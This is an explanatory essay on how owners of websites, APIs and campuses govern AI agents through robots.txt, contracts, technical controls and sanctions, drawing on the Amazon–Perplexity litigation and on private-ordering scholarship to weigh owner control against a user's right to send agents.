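# Venue Owners as De Facto Regulators of AI Agents

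## How the owner of a space comes to govern the agents in it

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to carry out tasks with real effects, such as buying, posting or booking, for a person or firm. Agents do most of this work in places that somebody else runs, such as a shop's website, a social network or a university's footpaths. Whoever runs such a place can write rules for agents, monitor them, admit or refuse them, and punish breaches. A private body that does all this without a legal mandate is a de facto regulator. This is part of a wider practice called private ordering, in which private parties make and enforce rules through property, contract, technology or social norms instead of through the state.

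Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* that until late 2025, agents were so far from being able to do what people wanted that nobody had to settle whether they should do it. Since then, they argue, the main limit on an agent has been whether other companies give it access.

### The parties and the places

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes agents from other software in two ways. Unlike chatbots, which interact only with their users, agents also interact with the outside world, for example by using a flight-booking site. They can also work from loose instructions, while traditional programs need their tasks spelled out.

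The *user* is the person or organisation whose instructions an agent acts on, and the *developer* is the firm that builds or supplies the agent. A *venue* is a physical or digital space where agents act and that one party controls. That party is the *owner*, even if it does not hold legal title. *Delegation* means a user authorises an agent to do what the user is already entitled to do.

One product usually serves many users at once. Chan and colleagues call each running copy, with its own user, history and tools, an agent instance. They note that two instances of the same product can behave differently and may deserve different treatment, and that agents are not legal entities. An owner with a complaint about an agent therefore has to find a person or company behind it.

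Four kinds of venue illustrate owners' rules in practice. On a campus, the agents are mostly wheeled robots. Stanford University's *Outdoor Robot Policy* requires permission to run a robot on the university's roads, bike paths or pavements. To be approved, a robot must fit the university's mission, break no law, be safe, respect people's privacy and not interfere with teaching, research or other activities. A university does not always set the rules, though. When delivery robots came to the University of Minnesota, the city's permits limited them to five miles per hour and required them to obey traffic laws and yield, according to MPR News' *Robot delivery approved for the U of M campus* (2024).

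Pattison and colleagues list the New York Times among several websites that restrict automated access in their terms of service, the contract an owner sets for using its venue. eBay's terms are more specific. Since 20 February 2026, its user agreement has named "buy-for-me agents" among the automated tools that nobody may use on the site without eBay's express prior permission, according to Value Added Resource's *eBay Explicitly Bans AI “Buy For Me” Agents*.

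The fourth kind of venue is the application programming interface, or API, which lets outside software connect on the owner's terms. The business-software company SAP (2026) forbids customers to connect its APIs to AI systems that plan or carry out sequences of API calls, except through pathways that SAP has endorsed. Six months after that policy, SAP's chief technology officer told a reporter that the company follows an open strategy and that outside agents have full interoperability through SAP's agent gateway (Tredger, 2026, *SAP beefs up Business AI Platform and Joule*). The two positions are compatible, because other firms' agents may connect through a gateway that SAP builds and monitors. Salesforce, another supplier of business software, admits third-party agents to its APIs under mandatory protocols, one of which forbids developers to mask the connecting software's identity.

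None of these owners needed a mandate to govern agents. An agent can act only through an interface that somebody runs. In *On the Institutional Origins of the Agentic Web*, Chaffer calls the result "bottleneck power", meaning that those who control the interfaces in effect determine which agents can act and under what conditions.

### From request to lawsuit

Owners have four instruments, which rise in force from a request through a contract and a technical control to a sanction.

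Site owners usually use a public text file, robots.txt, to ask automated visitors to stay out of some or all of their pages. The file does not block anyone by itself. *The 2025 Cloudflare Radar Year in Review* (Belson, 2025) compares its directives to a "keep out" sign. eBay began with such a request. Modern Retail (2025) found that in late 2025 the company added a "Robots & Agent Policy" to its file, prohibiting buy-for-me agents and any process that tries to place orders without human review. A copy of the file from 6 October did not contain that language.

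Developers disagree about whether robots.txt applies to an agent that a person has sent. Amazon promises that its crawlers honour robots.txt, with a partial exception for Amzn-User, which fetches live pages to answer customers' questions. Amazon warns that Amzn-User might not follow every directive, since a user can initiate its actions.

A contract gives the owner something to enforce. After the robots.txt notice, eBay put nearly the same words into its user agreement. The old agreement had already forbidden robots, scrapers and "other automated means" without permission, so the amendment perhaps clarified the rule more than it changed it. Amazon's rules are more detailed. An archived copy of its terms for shoppers, in ConductAtlas' *Agent Transparency and Access Requirements* (2026), requires every agent to give its name in each request it sends, to answer truthfully when a prompt tests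 whether it is human, and to stay away if Amazon has asked it to. That last duty is stricter than what Amazon promises other sites on behalf of Amzn-User. Because the agent's name is also the product's name, a request to stay away can shut out every user's instance of that product, regardless of what any single instance has done.

Similar rules took effect for Amazon's sellers on 4 March 2026. Under Amazon's *Business Solutions Agreement updates effective March 4, 2026*, continuing to sell after that date counted as acceptance. Because Amazon drafts the agreement, it also defines the terms. In the replies below the notice, one seller asked whether a service that recovers reimbursements would count as an "agent", and another asked whether "automated software" covered the ordinary tool that collects new orders.

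A technical control works whether or not anyone has agreed to it. Owners cap how many requests a visitor may send in a given time (a rate limit), require credentials that they issue, or block a visitor outright. SAP sets rate limits and quotas for its APIs and reserves the right to slow down, suspend or end a customer's access. Many websites leave this work to a network company such as Cloudflare, which handles traffic for more than 20% of the web and blocks AI training crawlers by default on new domains. Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear, in *Content Independence Day, one year on*, describe Cloudflare's tools as "far more effective than voluntary standards like robots.txt". They work for Cloudflare, which sells those tools, but the comparison is hard to dispute for crawlers that identify themselves. Pattison and colleagues describe an arms race with agents that operate a browser as a person would,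 in which each new barrier is soon followed by a way around it.

Sanctions come last. The *Amazon Conditions of Use* (2026), archived by ConductAtlas, say that Amazon may refuse service, close accounts or cancel orders "in its sole discretion", and make the customer responsible for everything that happens under the account. Pattison and colleagues report that a senior product executive at the social network X threatened to ban any user who experimented with automated access in the style of OpenClaw, an agent that can work through its user's own browser. In both cases the penalty falls on the user, because an agent has no account of its own to lose. Lawsuits usually target the developer instead, as when Amazon sued Perplexity over its shopping agent Comet in November 2025.

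SAP's API policy is little more than a page long. Under it, the company makes the rules, monitors compliance, decides what counts as a breach and sets the penalty, much as a public regulator does.

### One purchase

Suppose a user asks an agent to find a water filter that fits a certain jug, costs less than $30 and arrives by Friday, and to buy it. Other parties make decisions at each of these points:

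1. Before the user has typed anything, the developer has settled, through training and through the tools it attached, what the agent is able and willing to do.
2. The agent compares prices and reviews on several websites. Each site's owner, or the network company that filters the site's traffic, decides whether the pages load.
3. The agent chooses a seller on Amazon. It must identify itself there, and if Amazon has told this agent to keep out, the errand ends, whatever the user wants.
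4. The agent signs in to the user's account. Some owners forbid users to share their credentials at all.
5. The agent places the order. Had it chosen eBay, it would have needed eBay's permission in advance.
6. A card network handles the payment. Mastercard and Visa have each put forward schemes for agent payments, which Chaffer describes; Mastercard's rests on credentials that show who authorised the agent and make its actions traceable.
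7. Amazon can still cancel the order afterwards.

The user makes only the first decision. Private companies make the rest, and although the developer and the card network have a say, the marketplace owner decides most often. Chaffer proposes that the user's delegation should govern on whose behalf an agent acts, and the platform's permission should govern where it may act. In the purchase above, however, Amazon's permission also governs how the agent must present itself and whether the sale stands.

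### Agents, search crawlers and training crawlers

Owners wrote many of their rules for crawlers, which are programs that fetch web pages in bulk. Cloudflare sorts AI crawling by purpose. Training crawlers collect text that developers use to build models. Search crawlers index pages so that an AI product can find and link to them. "User action" covers visits prompted by a person's request, and Cloudflare gives the example of someone planning a holiday who asks for flights. Some operators use one crawler for several purposes. Google uses the same crawler for search indexing and AI training, so a site's owner cannot refuse the training without risking the indexing.

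Training dwarfs the rest. In 2025 training crawlers made up to 32 times as many requests as user-action visitors, by Belson's figures for Cloudflare's network, though that was the peak and not the average. The gap has since narrowed. TechnologyChecker's *AI Crawler Statistics Q3 2026* (2026), which draws on Cloudflare's public data, gives these shares of requests from verified AI crawlers:

| Declared purpose | July–September 2025 | July–September 2026 |
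|---|---|---|
| Training | 40.82% | 47.62% |
| Mixed | 55.59% | 38.86% |
| Search | 1.32% | 8.26% |
| User action | 1.82% | 3.66% |
| Undeclared | 0.45% | 1.60% |

Training requests outnumbered user-action requests by about 13 to 1 in the third quarter of 2026, down from about 22 to 1 a year earlier. If mixed-purpose crawlers count as training crawlers, the 2026 ratio is nearer 24 to 1. Cloudflare has also relabelled the series twice since July, moving requests into and out of the training category, and the September figures were provisional. The ratio is therefore only a rough, order-of-magnitude estimate.

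It probably also undercounts agents, because the table covers only crawlers that Cloudflare has verified, sorted by the purpose their operators declare. An agent working in its user's logged-in browser can look like the user to a website, in which case it isn't counted. Most of the activity in the category is page-fetching for chatbots, which is a much more limited task than placing an order.

Larger claims about automated traffic need similar care. Weiss and colleagues write that agent traffic crossed a threshold in 2026 because more than half of internet traffic is now non-human. But TechnologyChecker's *Web Traffic Statistics Q3 2026* (2026) puts bots of every kind at 35.49% of requests on Cloudflare's network. The choice of measure may explain the difference. Belson reports that humans made only 47% of requests for web pages (excluding images and other files) in early December 2025. Even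 on that measure, most bot requests had nothing to do with AI, since AI bots other than Google's averaged 4.2% of page requests over the year.

These distinctions matter because a rule that suits one kind of visitor may not suit another. eBay's robots.txt notice covers bulk scraping and buy-for-me agents in a single sentence. Pattison and colleagues object to treating the two alike. They argue that a scraper does something no human visitor could do, often for a rival's profit, while a properly delegated agent can keep to what its user could do by hand and is entitled to do. They concede that agents can also act like scrapers. An agent can work at superhuman scale, and one asked to choose a restaurant may scrape reviews from many pages. The software's behavior at a given moment therefore seems a better guide than its type, but it is also harder for an owner to observe.

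### Two tests

An owner's rule is *effective* only if it both changes what agents do and reduces harm. For example, a rate limit that slows down agents that were doing no damage changes their behaviour without reducing harm.

*Legitimacy* depends on whether the owner has a good claim to decide, gives reasons, can be challenged and stays within the law. Stanford does fairly well on reasons because it states five conditions that applicants can read beforehand. SAP also gives reasons, including system health, security and equitable access, but the same policy bars customers from using its APIs for competitive analysis, which appears to serve a commercial interest. Amazon reserves "sole discretion", which does not commit it to any reason.

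A rule can do well on one test and badly on the other. A robots.txt request coerces nobody, so it is easy to defend, but agents can easily ignore it. A network-level block may work far better, but Pattison and colleagues complain that platforms often block agents or degrade their access in secret, so users may not learn that there was a decision to contest.

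## The case for letting owners decide

Owners mainly argue that whoever runs a venue should govern it. Amazon made this argument in August 2026, when it asked an appeals court to rehear its case against Perplexity's shopping agent. According to MLex's *Amazon asks US appeals court to revisit case against Perplexity AI* (2026), Amazon told the judges that agents expose owners and the public to "rogue actions and unintended consequences" that site owners are "entitled, and best positioned, to guard against".

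Owners have a good case that they are best positioned to regulate agents. An owner pays for much of the damage an agent does, because it runs the servers, refunds the fraudulent orders and answers the complaints. In *Delegation Rights*, Zhang and Xu (2026) want limits on owners' power but accept that automated account use can overload systems, weaken the signals that owners use to detect fraud and expose other people's data. The owner also sees each request, log-in and order as it arrives, while a public agency would have to ask for the records afterwards.

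Owners can change their rules quickly, too. eBay extended its ban on buy-for-me agents from robots.txt to its user agreement within months. Amazon sued Perplexity under a much older rule, the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 (CFAA), which punishes unauthorised access to a computer. Customers can also leave an owner that governs badly, an option they don't have with a public agency.

### The reasons owners give

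Amazon says its concern is security. According to Press Gazette, the company claims that Perplexity's covert access to its store poses "considerable risks" to customers, including cyberattacks. Amazon says it told Perplexity's executives at least five times between November 2024 and October 2025 that their agents could not enter the store covertly, and that the agents kept doing so. An agent signed in to a customer's account can reach payment details, delivery addresses and past orders, so a faulty or hijacked agent could do real harm.

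Publishers' reasons have more to do with money. The News/Media Alliance (2026), which represents more than 2,200 American publishers, filed a brief supporting Amazon in April 2026. The Alliance cites an estimate that a deep investigation can cost a newsroom up to $300,000 and six months of a reporter's time, and argues that publishers can recover such sums only if they control access to their work. Subscriptions depend on a paywall, advertisers want proof that they are reaching people, and affiliate links, which earn a publisher commission on readers' purchases, work only when humans follow them. The Alliance therefore wants owners to be able to refuse an agent even when a paying subscriber has given it a password.

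That argument fits newspapers better than shops. An agent that reads an article for its user takes away the human attention that the publisher sells. A shop still makes a sale when an agent buys a water filter, though it loses the chance to show the user adverts and suggestions, which may be worth a lot to it. Some owners also run their own agents, which gives them a commercial motive to keep rivals out.

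Amazon and the publishers agree that a user's permission is not enough. In the News/Media Alliance's summary, ordinary users cannot "pass along" their access to password-protected areas once the owner has told the third party to stay out. But on 4 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, lifted an injunction against Perplexity because Amazon was unlikely to show that Perplexity, rather than the user, was accessing Amazon's computers, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity's AI Agents*.

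### Ranchers and merchants who kept order themselves

The academic case for private ordering draws on studies of communities that settle their disputes with little help from the state. In *Of Coase and Cattle*, Ellickson (1986) studied what happens in Shasta County, California, when cattle stray onto a neighbour's land. The county's governing board could switch an area from "open range", where a rancher generally owes nothing for accidental trespass on unfenced land, to "closed range", where the rancher is liable for any damage. It had closed parts of the range dozens of times since 1945. Ellickson found no instance in which a switch changed how a dispute was settled, as it should have if people were relying on the law.

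Residents instead followed a norm that the owner of livestock is responsible for what the animals do. Victims put up with small losses and kept a rough mental account of who owed whom. When a neighbour ran up too large a debt, they gossiped, and if that failed, they might drive the neighbour's cattle somewhere inconvenient or threaten to shoot the animals. Nobody Ellickson met, including the lawyers and judges, had a complete working knowledge of trespass law.

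The system worked poorly on one rancher, whom Ellickson calls Frank Ellis. Ellis had lived in the county for only about a decade and cared little what people there thought of him. Neither gossip nor a report to the cattlemen's association changed his behaviour. His neighbours eventually petitioned the county to close the range, and one of them sued. Ellis's insurer paid $400 to settle.

Bernstein (1992), in *Opting Out of the Legal System*, studied a more formal arrangement, the New York Diamond Dealers Club. Its 2,000 members could make a binding deal with a handshake and a few customary words. On joining, they agreed in writing to take disputes with one another to the club's arbitrators instead of a court. A New York court could take three years to reach a judgment, a damaging delay for a dealer with little spare cash. The arbitrators had to decide within ten days of a hearing. If the loser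 paid promptly, the club kept the dispute secret. If not, it posted the judgment with the loser's photograph and told the other exchanges in a worldwide federation of twenty. Bernstein concludes that dealers followed the rules more out of fear for their reputations than because of the arbitration.

Bernstein's later study, *Private Commercial Law in the Cotton Industry* (2001), describes a private legal system that cotton traders had used since the mid-1800s, with low costs and prompt compliance. Its arbitrators gave written reasons, unlike the diamond club's. Bernstein also reports that some traders punished lightly. They might refuse to deal for a set period or spread a little gossip before cooperating again.

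A simple model from the economist Robert Sugden, used in Bernstein's diamond study, helps to explain why such systems hold together. Two traders meet repeatedly, and each punishes a cheat in the next round. Let *b* be what a trader gains when the other side behaves honestly, *c* what the trader's own honesty costs, and *p* the chance that the two will deal again. Cheating saves *c* now but loses *b* in the next round, if there is one, so honesty is more profitable when *p* × *b* is greater than *c*. If *c* is $20 and *b* is $100, the chance of another deal has to be above 20%.

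These studies are good evidence that a group can govern itself, but they offer weaker support for letting an owner set the rules. No rancher in Shasta County made the rules for all the others, and the diamond dealers elected their arbitrators from among themselves. Amazon's shoppers and the developers of their agents, by contrast, have no vote on Amazon's rules.

### Platforms as regulators

The economists Kevin Boudreau and Andrei Hagiu studied businesses in a position closer to that of Amazon or eBay. Their paper *Platform Rules* (2009) covers multi-sided platforms, which bring together distinct groups such as buyers and sellers. Its cases are Facebook, the programming-contest site TopCoder, the Roppongi Hills development in Tokyo and Harvard Business School. They found that all four shaped participants' behaviour through combinations of contracts, technology and information as well as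 prices, and that these non-price tools were central to how the businesses worked.

The reasoning is that one participant's conduct affects the rest. A seller of fakes drives buyers away from honest sellers too, but no single seller has much reason to police the market. The platform does, because it earns from everybody's trade. *Platform Governance and Regulation* (Parker, Van Alstyne and Choudary, 2015) borrows an idea from a lecture by the economist Jean Tirole, that a platform acts as a licensing authority, a price regulator, a competition authority and an enforcer. Amazon acts as a licensing authority when it decides which agents may enter, and as an enforcer when it closes an account.

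Parker and his co-authors count monopoly power among the problems that platform governance can solve, which is doubtful where the platform is itself the monopolist. An owner has good reason to stop an agent that drives away its other customers, but less reason to care about harm that falls outside the venue. It may also profit from excluding an agent that everyone else would welcome. Four case studies of established venues cannot show how often owners regulate well.

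### Whether agents fit the conditions

This research suggests that private ordering works best when the parties deal with each other repeatedly, share information about conduct, can impose sanctions that hurt, and are free to leave. AI agents meet these conditions unevenly.

A large developer's agents may visit the same marketplace every day, so the two sides are almost certain to meet again. But repetition helped in Shasta County partly because most residents expected to be sometimes the victim and sometimes the offender, so it made sense to overlook small losses. Amazon and Perplexity had no such balance, because Perplexity's agent needed Amazon's store and Amazon evidently saw little that it needed in return. By Amazon's account, at least five warnings changed nothing, and the two companies ended up in court. An anonymous developer who gives an agent away may resemble Frank Ellis even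 more closely, with no local reputation to protect.

Venue owners could share information about agents at least as well as diamond dealers shared information about one another. Bernstein found the diamond trade already moving from word of mouth towards technology, with proposals for an international database of arbitration judgments and a fax machine in every exchange. A network company such as Cloudflare can observe visitors at many venues and could circulate similar information about agents. But an owner cannot report a developer without knowing which one sent the agent, and a record kept by product name would lump careful users together with reckless ones.

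A ban from Amazon is a serious sanction because it makes a shopping agent much less useful, but it also harms the product's blameless users. The diamond club's arbitrators suspended members more often than they expelled them, because an expelled dealer may feel there is nothing left to lose by suing. Venue owners could easily adapt the cotton traders' short refusals to deal into temporary blocks or lower rate limits, milder steps that SAP's policy already allows.

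The option to leave disciplined some of the institutions Bernstein studied. Dealers who left a newly formed club in Los Angeles gave its lack of arbitration as one reason, and exchanges competing for foreign traders had to monitor their members' honesty. Ranchers could not easily move their land. But the option to leave matters more where one party can shut the others out, as an owner can, and no rancher had that power.

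Competition between venues can also make rules harder to keep. HEC Paris' *Digital Platforms Now Write Rules*, on Madhulika Kaul's research into platforms as private regulators, reports that competing platforms weaken compliance by encouraging circumvention. A shop eager for agents' business might admit an agent that its rivals had banned for good reason.

### Consent to standard terms

To join the club, a diamond dealer applied, waited ten days while the club displayed the applicant's photograph so members could object, and then signed, whereas people join Amazon by clicking. The legal scholar Margaret Jane Radin argues in *Boilerplate* (2013) that standard terms often lack real consent. People rarely read them, could not change them if they did, and may not know that they have given up a right. Amazon's sellers, for instance, accepted its rules on agents just by continuing to sell. Radin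 also objects that a firm imposing the same terms on millions of people can replace rights that a legislature gave them with its own rules.

An owner can reply that its right to refuse an agent never depended on the user's consent. A shopkeeper may turn away a customer's assistant without the customer's agreement, and the News/Media Alliance similarly argues that a customer's log-in does not authorise Perplexity to enter Amazon's systems. This is a reasonable defence of simply refusing an agent, but it does not justify terms that impose something on the user, such as Amazon's rule that customers are responsible for everything that happens under their accounts.

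Owners can also argue that developers, unlike shoppers, usually know the rules. If Amazon's account is right, it objected to Perplexity directly, so Perplexity can hardly claim that it missed them. The consent objection is therefore weak when a developer raises it for itself, though it still largely applies to shoppers, who lose the use of an agent under terms they had no part in writing.

Standard terms are practical because no marketplace could negotiate separately with millions of customers, and few customers would want it to. The diamond club's bylaws were also standard, but its members could read what they were signing and vote for the people who would apply the rules. An online marketplace could offer its users some version of both.

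### Venues that are hard to leave

The diamond club also shows what can go wrong when leaving is hard. Members handled about 80% of the rough diamonds entering the United States, so a dealer outside the club was at a disadvantage. In the early 1980s the club expelled a member, Martin Rapaport, officially for insulting the trade in the press. Bernstein writes that the real reason was his published price list. Such lists gave retailers a better idea of what wholesalers had paid, which reduced manufacturers' margins.

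The club also sued Rapaport for price-fixing, and the publicity led the Federal Trade Commission to investigate the club, although the commission later dropped the case. Rapaport challenged his expulsion in court, settled and returned. By the time Bernstein wrote, he sat on the board of arbitrators and the trade had accepted his list. The club had also stopped expelling members until a court had confirmed the arbitrators' decision. Outside pressure seems to have restrained the club more than any threat by members to leave. Agents that compare prices could squeeze sellers as Rapaport's list did, and a marketplace owner who excludes such an agent may have mixed motives too.

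Leaving can also become harder over time. A user may spend months fitting an agent to one company's system while the developer adapts the product to the same system, and neither can take all of that work elsewhere. The system's owner can then threaten to exclude the agent and demand a larger share of the gains, which economists call hold-up. In Zhang and Xu's model, users and developers expect this and invest too little from the start. The simulations illustrate the mechanism but do not estimate its size on any real platform.

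Owners can fairly answer part of this by pointing out that barring an agent does not bar its user, who can still sign in and shop by hand. Most owners also have far less market power than Amazon. The Alliance's members range from the largest newspapers to hyperlocal publications, and a reader who dislikes one site's rules can often find the news on another. A law written to restrain the biggest marketplace might also stop a small publisher from enforcing the paywall that keeps it in business. Zhang and Xu's model partly supports owners. In it, owner control does better when protecting infrastructure, identity, privacy and third parties matters most, and worse when most of the value comes from what users and developers build.

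These answers are convincing for a local newspaper but much less so for a supplier like SAP. If a company runs its accounts and orders on SAP's software and dislikes a new rule about agents, it cannot switch suppliers quickly. Having staff do the work by hand is also a poor substitute if the company bought the agent to take over thousands of routine steps.

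## The case for a user's right to send an agent

Supporters of a right to send agents think a venue owner should need a good reason to bar an agent, even if the user can still do the work by hand.

Pattison and colleagues make a careful version of the argument, which has five steps:

1. A user is entitled to do something in a venue, such as read an article or buy a kettle.
2. People who act through a delegate exercise their own entitlement, and the delegate does not claim a separate one.
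3. An agent is a delegate of this kind if it does only what the user has authorised, for the user's purposes, and within the limits that bind the user.
4. An owner who refuses the agent is therefore restricting the user.
5. There should be a strong presumption against such restrictions.

One argument for a user's right to send an agent compares the agent to a medical surrogate. When a patient cannot make decisions, a surrogate makes them with the patient's authority, and a hospital that ignored the surrogate would be ignoring the patient. The comparison explains delegation well, but it understates the difficulty of showing that the user has a right to delegate in the first place. A patient's right to decide about treatment does not come from the hospital, whereas a shopper's permission to use Amazon's store does come from Amazon. Amazon could reply that it only gave people permission to shop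 in person, much as a gym lets a member exercise but not send a friend instead.

Pattison and colleagues accept that owners may, in principle, forbid users to lend their access to another person. The obvious reason, they argue, is that the borrower might otherwise have paid for access. An AI agent would never have been a paying customer, so this reason does not apply to it. That is true of the software but less clearly true of its developer, who may profit from each visit. Agency law, the body of rules on acting for others, partly addresses this concern, because an agent that gathers training data for its developer while running a user's errand has overstepped its authority. A commission from a seller is harder to classify, because the user may have agreed to it in the developer's standard terms.

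### Three principles and a test

Pattison and colleagues combine delegation with two other principles, transparency and proportional restriction. Transparency would require owners to disclose what access they allow agents, what they block and why. It would also require agents to identify themselves and whoever authorised them. Where a user could have visited anonymously, the agent could withhold the user's name and prove only that somebody had authorised it.

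Venue owners already want agents to identify themselves. In a cease-and-desist letter to Perplexity, Amazon (2025) insisted that shopping agents "must operate transparently" so that a service provider can monitor them and restrict harmful conduct. But developers have little reason to accept that duty if owners accept none in return, because an agent that identifies itself is easy to block. Developers would probably be more willing if owners had to justify blocking.

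Under proportional restriction, an owner may limit agents only in response to a concrete risk. The evidence can come from incidents and audits, or from safety tests that reveal a credible way for that class of agent to do harm. The restriction must then pass a three-part test, which the authors take from constitutional law:

- **Rational connection:** the restriction is well suited to achieving its stated aim.
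- **Necessity:** no less restrictive measure would achieve the same aim.
- **Balance:** the costs of the restriction do not outweigh its benefits.

They also sort the reasons that an owner might give:

| Can justify a restriction | Probably cannot |
|---|---|
| Server load and infrastructure costs | Keeping users' data locked in |
| Preventing fraud and abuse | Protecting a competitive position |
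| Safety, such as stopping agents from buying controlled substances | Favouring the owner's own agent |
| Protecting other people's privacy | Shutting out rival agents |
| Preventing acts that would be unlawful if the user did them | Speculation about what might go wrong |
| Preserving spaces for humans, in exceptional cases | Preserving advertising revenue, though the authors are less sure of this |

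### A ban at checkout

eBay's ban on buy-for-me agents is a useful rule to try the test on. Rinehart (2026), in *The Coming Fight to Define the Agentic Web*, contrasts it with the approach of Shopify, which supplies software to online shops. Shopify requires such agents to include a step in which a human reviews the order, and it directs developers to build its own checkout technology into their tools.

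Suppose eBay defended its ban as a way to pursue the legitimate aims of preventing fraud and mistaken orders. The ban is rationally connected to preventing mistaken orders, since an agent that complies with it places no orders. It probably does less to prevent fraud, because someone using a stolen card is unlikely to obey the user agreement.

Necessity is harder to show. A user who sees the item, price and delivery address before paying can catch many mistakes, so Shopify's review step looks like a less restrictive way to get most of the benefit. eBay could object that an agent working in the user's browser might press the confirm button itself. Sending a confirmation to the user's phone would partly solve that.

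The result also depends on how eBay describes its aim. Only a ban can ensure that no agent ever places a wrong order, but a review step may be enough to keep agents from making mistakes more often than people do. Anyone applying the test would have to stop owners from choosing an aim that only a ban could meet.

Whether a ban on agents would save more than it costs depends on numbers that outsiders don't have. As an invented example, suppose one agent order in 1,000 goes wrong and each mistake costs eBay $40 to fix. The average cost is four cents an order, and a ban would probably cost buyers and sellers more than it saved. If one order in 20 goes wrong, the average cost is $2, which could exceed what eBay earns on a cheap item. eBay could find out the real rate by admitting a few agents on trial, but it would learn very little under a complete ban.

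A blanket ban at checkout probably fails the necessity test, while a review requirement probably passes. eBay's rule allows agents that have the company's express permission, but it would do much better on the test if eBay published the conditions for permission and admitted every agent that met them.

### How far the right would go

The economists Alex Imas and Andrey Fradkin proposed a narrower right in January 2026. As Rinehart summarises it, users could deploy an agent if it met four conditions:

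- It works through the user's own browser and credentials.
- It acts only at the user's direction.
- It identifies itself as an AI agent acting for a specific user.
- It collects no more data than the transaction needs.

The first condition seems to exclude agents that browse from their developers' computers. Pattison and colleagues would admit these agents if the user had properly authorised them. Imas and Fradkin would also let platforms set reasonable security requirements and perhaps certify particular agents as safe, according to PPC Land's *Why your AI agent can't book flights yet*. But they oppose a platform that bans "bring-your-own" agents and offers only its own, which they call "bowling-shoe agents".

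*Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar, 2025) centres on the contrast between *platform agents*, which act for the company that controls them, and *agent advocates*, which act only for their users, as a lawyer should for a client. Asked to find a water filter, a platform agent might favour the platform's own brand or a seller that had bought adverts. An agent advocate could also make platforms easier to leave, for example by collecting posts from several social networks into one feed. A platform agent would tend to make leaving harder, because after years of learning a user's habits it would be hard to replace.

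Kapoor and colleagues expect platforms to do whatever they can to restrict agents that advocate for users. *Consumer Agents* (2026) describes how established businesses used legal or technical barriers to defeat earlier consumer tools, including a bargain-hunting shopping assistant and a filter for social media. Kapoor and colleagues therefore want competition regulators to consider stopping platforms from blocking agents on the pages humans use, and perhaps requiring platforms to provide APIs as well.

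Requiring companies to provide APIs is quite different from forbidding them to block agents. Rinehart objects that a mandate would override private contracts and force companies to re-engineer their systems before anyone has settled the standards. The re-engineering objection is strong against compulsory APIs but weaker against a rule that only forbids blocking, since an agent that uses ordinary web pages needs no new interface.

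The broadest proposal is in *Digital Freedom Depends on Access Rights* (Boulos, 2025), which calls for a legal right of access to the systems people depend on and to their own data, whatever tool they use. The argument is as much about liberty as about shopping. Boulos argues that private companies now hold power "akin to government" over digital life, and that agents could help individuals resist it. One example is Salesforce, which changed its terms to stop companies such as Glean, an AI search tool, from using data held in its messaging service Slack, including customers' own messages.

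The academic support is less independent than the number of papers suggests. Boulos, Kolt and Lazar are all among Pattison's co-authors, and Boulos works for Imbue, a company that builds tools for AI agents.

### Browsers, screen readers, ad blockers and personal shoppers

Supporters often compare agents with tools and helpers that owners already tolerate. The closest comparison is with a web browser. The digital-rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), Firefox maker Mozilla and three other organisations made this comparison in support of Perplexity.

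*Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026) describes Perplexity's Comet as three connected parts: an ordinary browser on the user's computer, an assistant that works inside the browser, and AI systems on Perplexity's servers that decide what the assistant does next. According to the brief, only the browser communicates with Amazon. If so, Amazon has about as much reason to refuse Comet as to refuse Firefox.

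The Ninth Circuit largely agreed. It called the assistant "a tool, not a person" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). The judges also thought that an injunction against it "would impair consumer choice" (MediaPost, 2026, *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban*). Amazon disputes the facts and has since accused Perplexity of telling the court something that evidence from Perplexity's own servers contradicts (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*).

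EFF may be right about the engineering, but Firefox shows a page and leaves the user to choose, while Comet's assistant can make choices with instructions from its developer's servers. An owner who doesn't mind which browser a customer uses may reasonably care about that difference.

EFF also warns that if websites could forbid any tool that changes how people use them, they could forbid password managers and screen readers, which read pages aloud for blind people. The worry has some basis, since in 2020 Facebook threatened the developers of the Friendly Social Browser with liability under anti-hacking laws because their product changed how people experienced Facebook.

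People who cannot use a website without a screen reader have a special claim to use one. Users who cannot manage a checkout page without an agent have a similar claim, and a ban on agents that applied to them would need a very strong justification. Most users want an agent because it saves time, which gives them a weaker claim. An agent can also let one person search 200 shops at once, which a screen reader cannot do.

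Pattison and colleagues point out that the law lets people use ad blockers, so users already have some say in how a page reaches them. But websites can turn away visitors who use ad blockers, and some do. The comparison therefore supports a legal freedom to use an agent, but not a right to have the owner admit it. The Ninth Circuit's ruling has the same limit. In a footnote, the judges wrote that it "does not impair Amazon's ability to regulate access" through its terms for users.

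The most intuitive comparison is between an AI agent and a human helper. In a blog post quoted in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Amazon Threatens Perplexity to Back Off from Its Shopping Site*, Perplexity accused Amazon of not believing "in your right to hire labor". Imas and Fradkin note that people may hire personal shoppers. Rinehart replies that a human shopper is slow, while software can run in many copies at once. Rinehart also says that travel agents have a legal (fiduciary) duty to put their clients first. The comparison supports a weaker right than Perplexity wants, because even Pattison and colleagues concede that an owner may refuse a human proxy.

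Buying tickets is harmless at human speed but can become a problem when software does it much faster. In comments published with McCarthy's article, the legal scholar Eric Goldman recalls a 2007 case that Ticketmaster won against RMG, whose software ticket brokers apparently used to buy up scarce tickets. Each broker might have been entitled to buy a ticket by hand, so the simplest form of the delegation argument would justify using the software too. Proportional restriction handles the case better, because a seller could use a purchase limit or a queue to give slower human buyers a fair chance.

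### Lost advertising, busy servers and human company

Agents threaten businesses that sell human attention. According to PPC Land, Imas and Fradkin argue that an agent can compare thousands of options across many sites without being drawn to sponsored products or to whatever is at the top of the page. Futurism quoted Perplexity as claiming that "Amazon wants to eliminate user rights so that it can sell more ads". Shoppers could gain from an agent that is less easily distracted than they are. EFF cites a 2016 ProPublica investigation, which found that Amazon's algorithm for ranking products by price hid the best deals from many customers.

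Pattison and colleagues doubt that protecting advertising income can justify a ban on agents. They add that the biggest platforms are poorly placed to defend advertising, since publishers have long accused these platforms of repackaging their work and depriving them of revenue. They also think agents could make new kinds of payment practical, because an agent can judge whether an article is worth a few cents when its user would not bother. Kapoor and colleagues suggest that an agent could read the article first and, if it decided not to pay, provably forget it.

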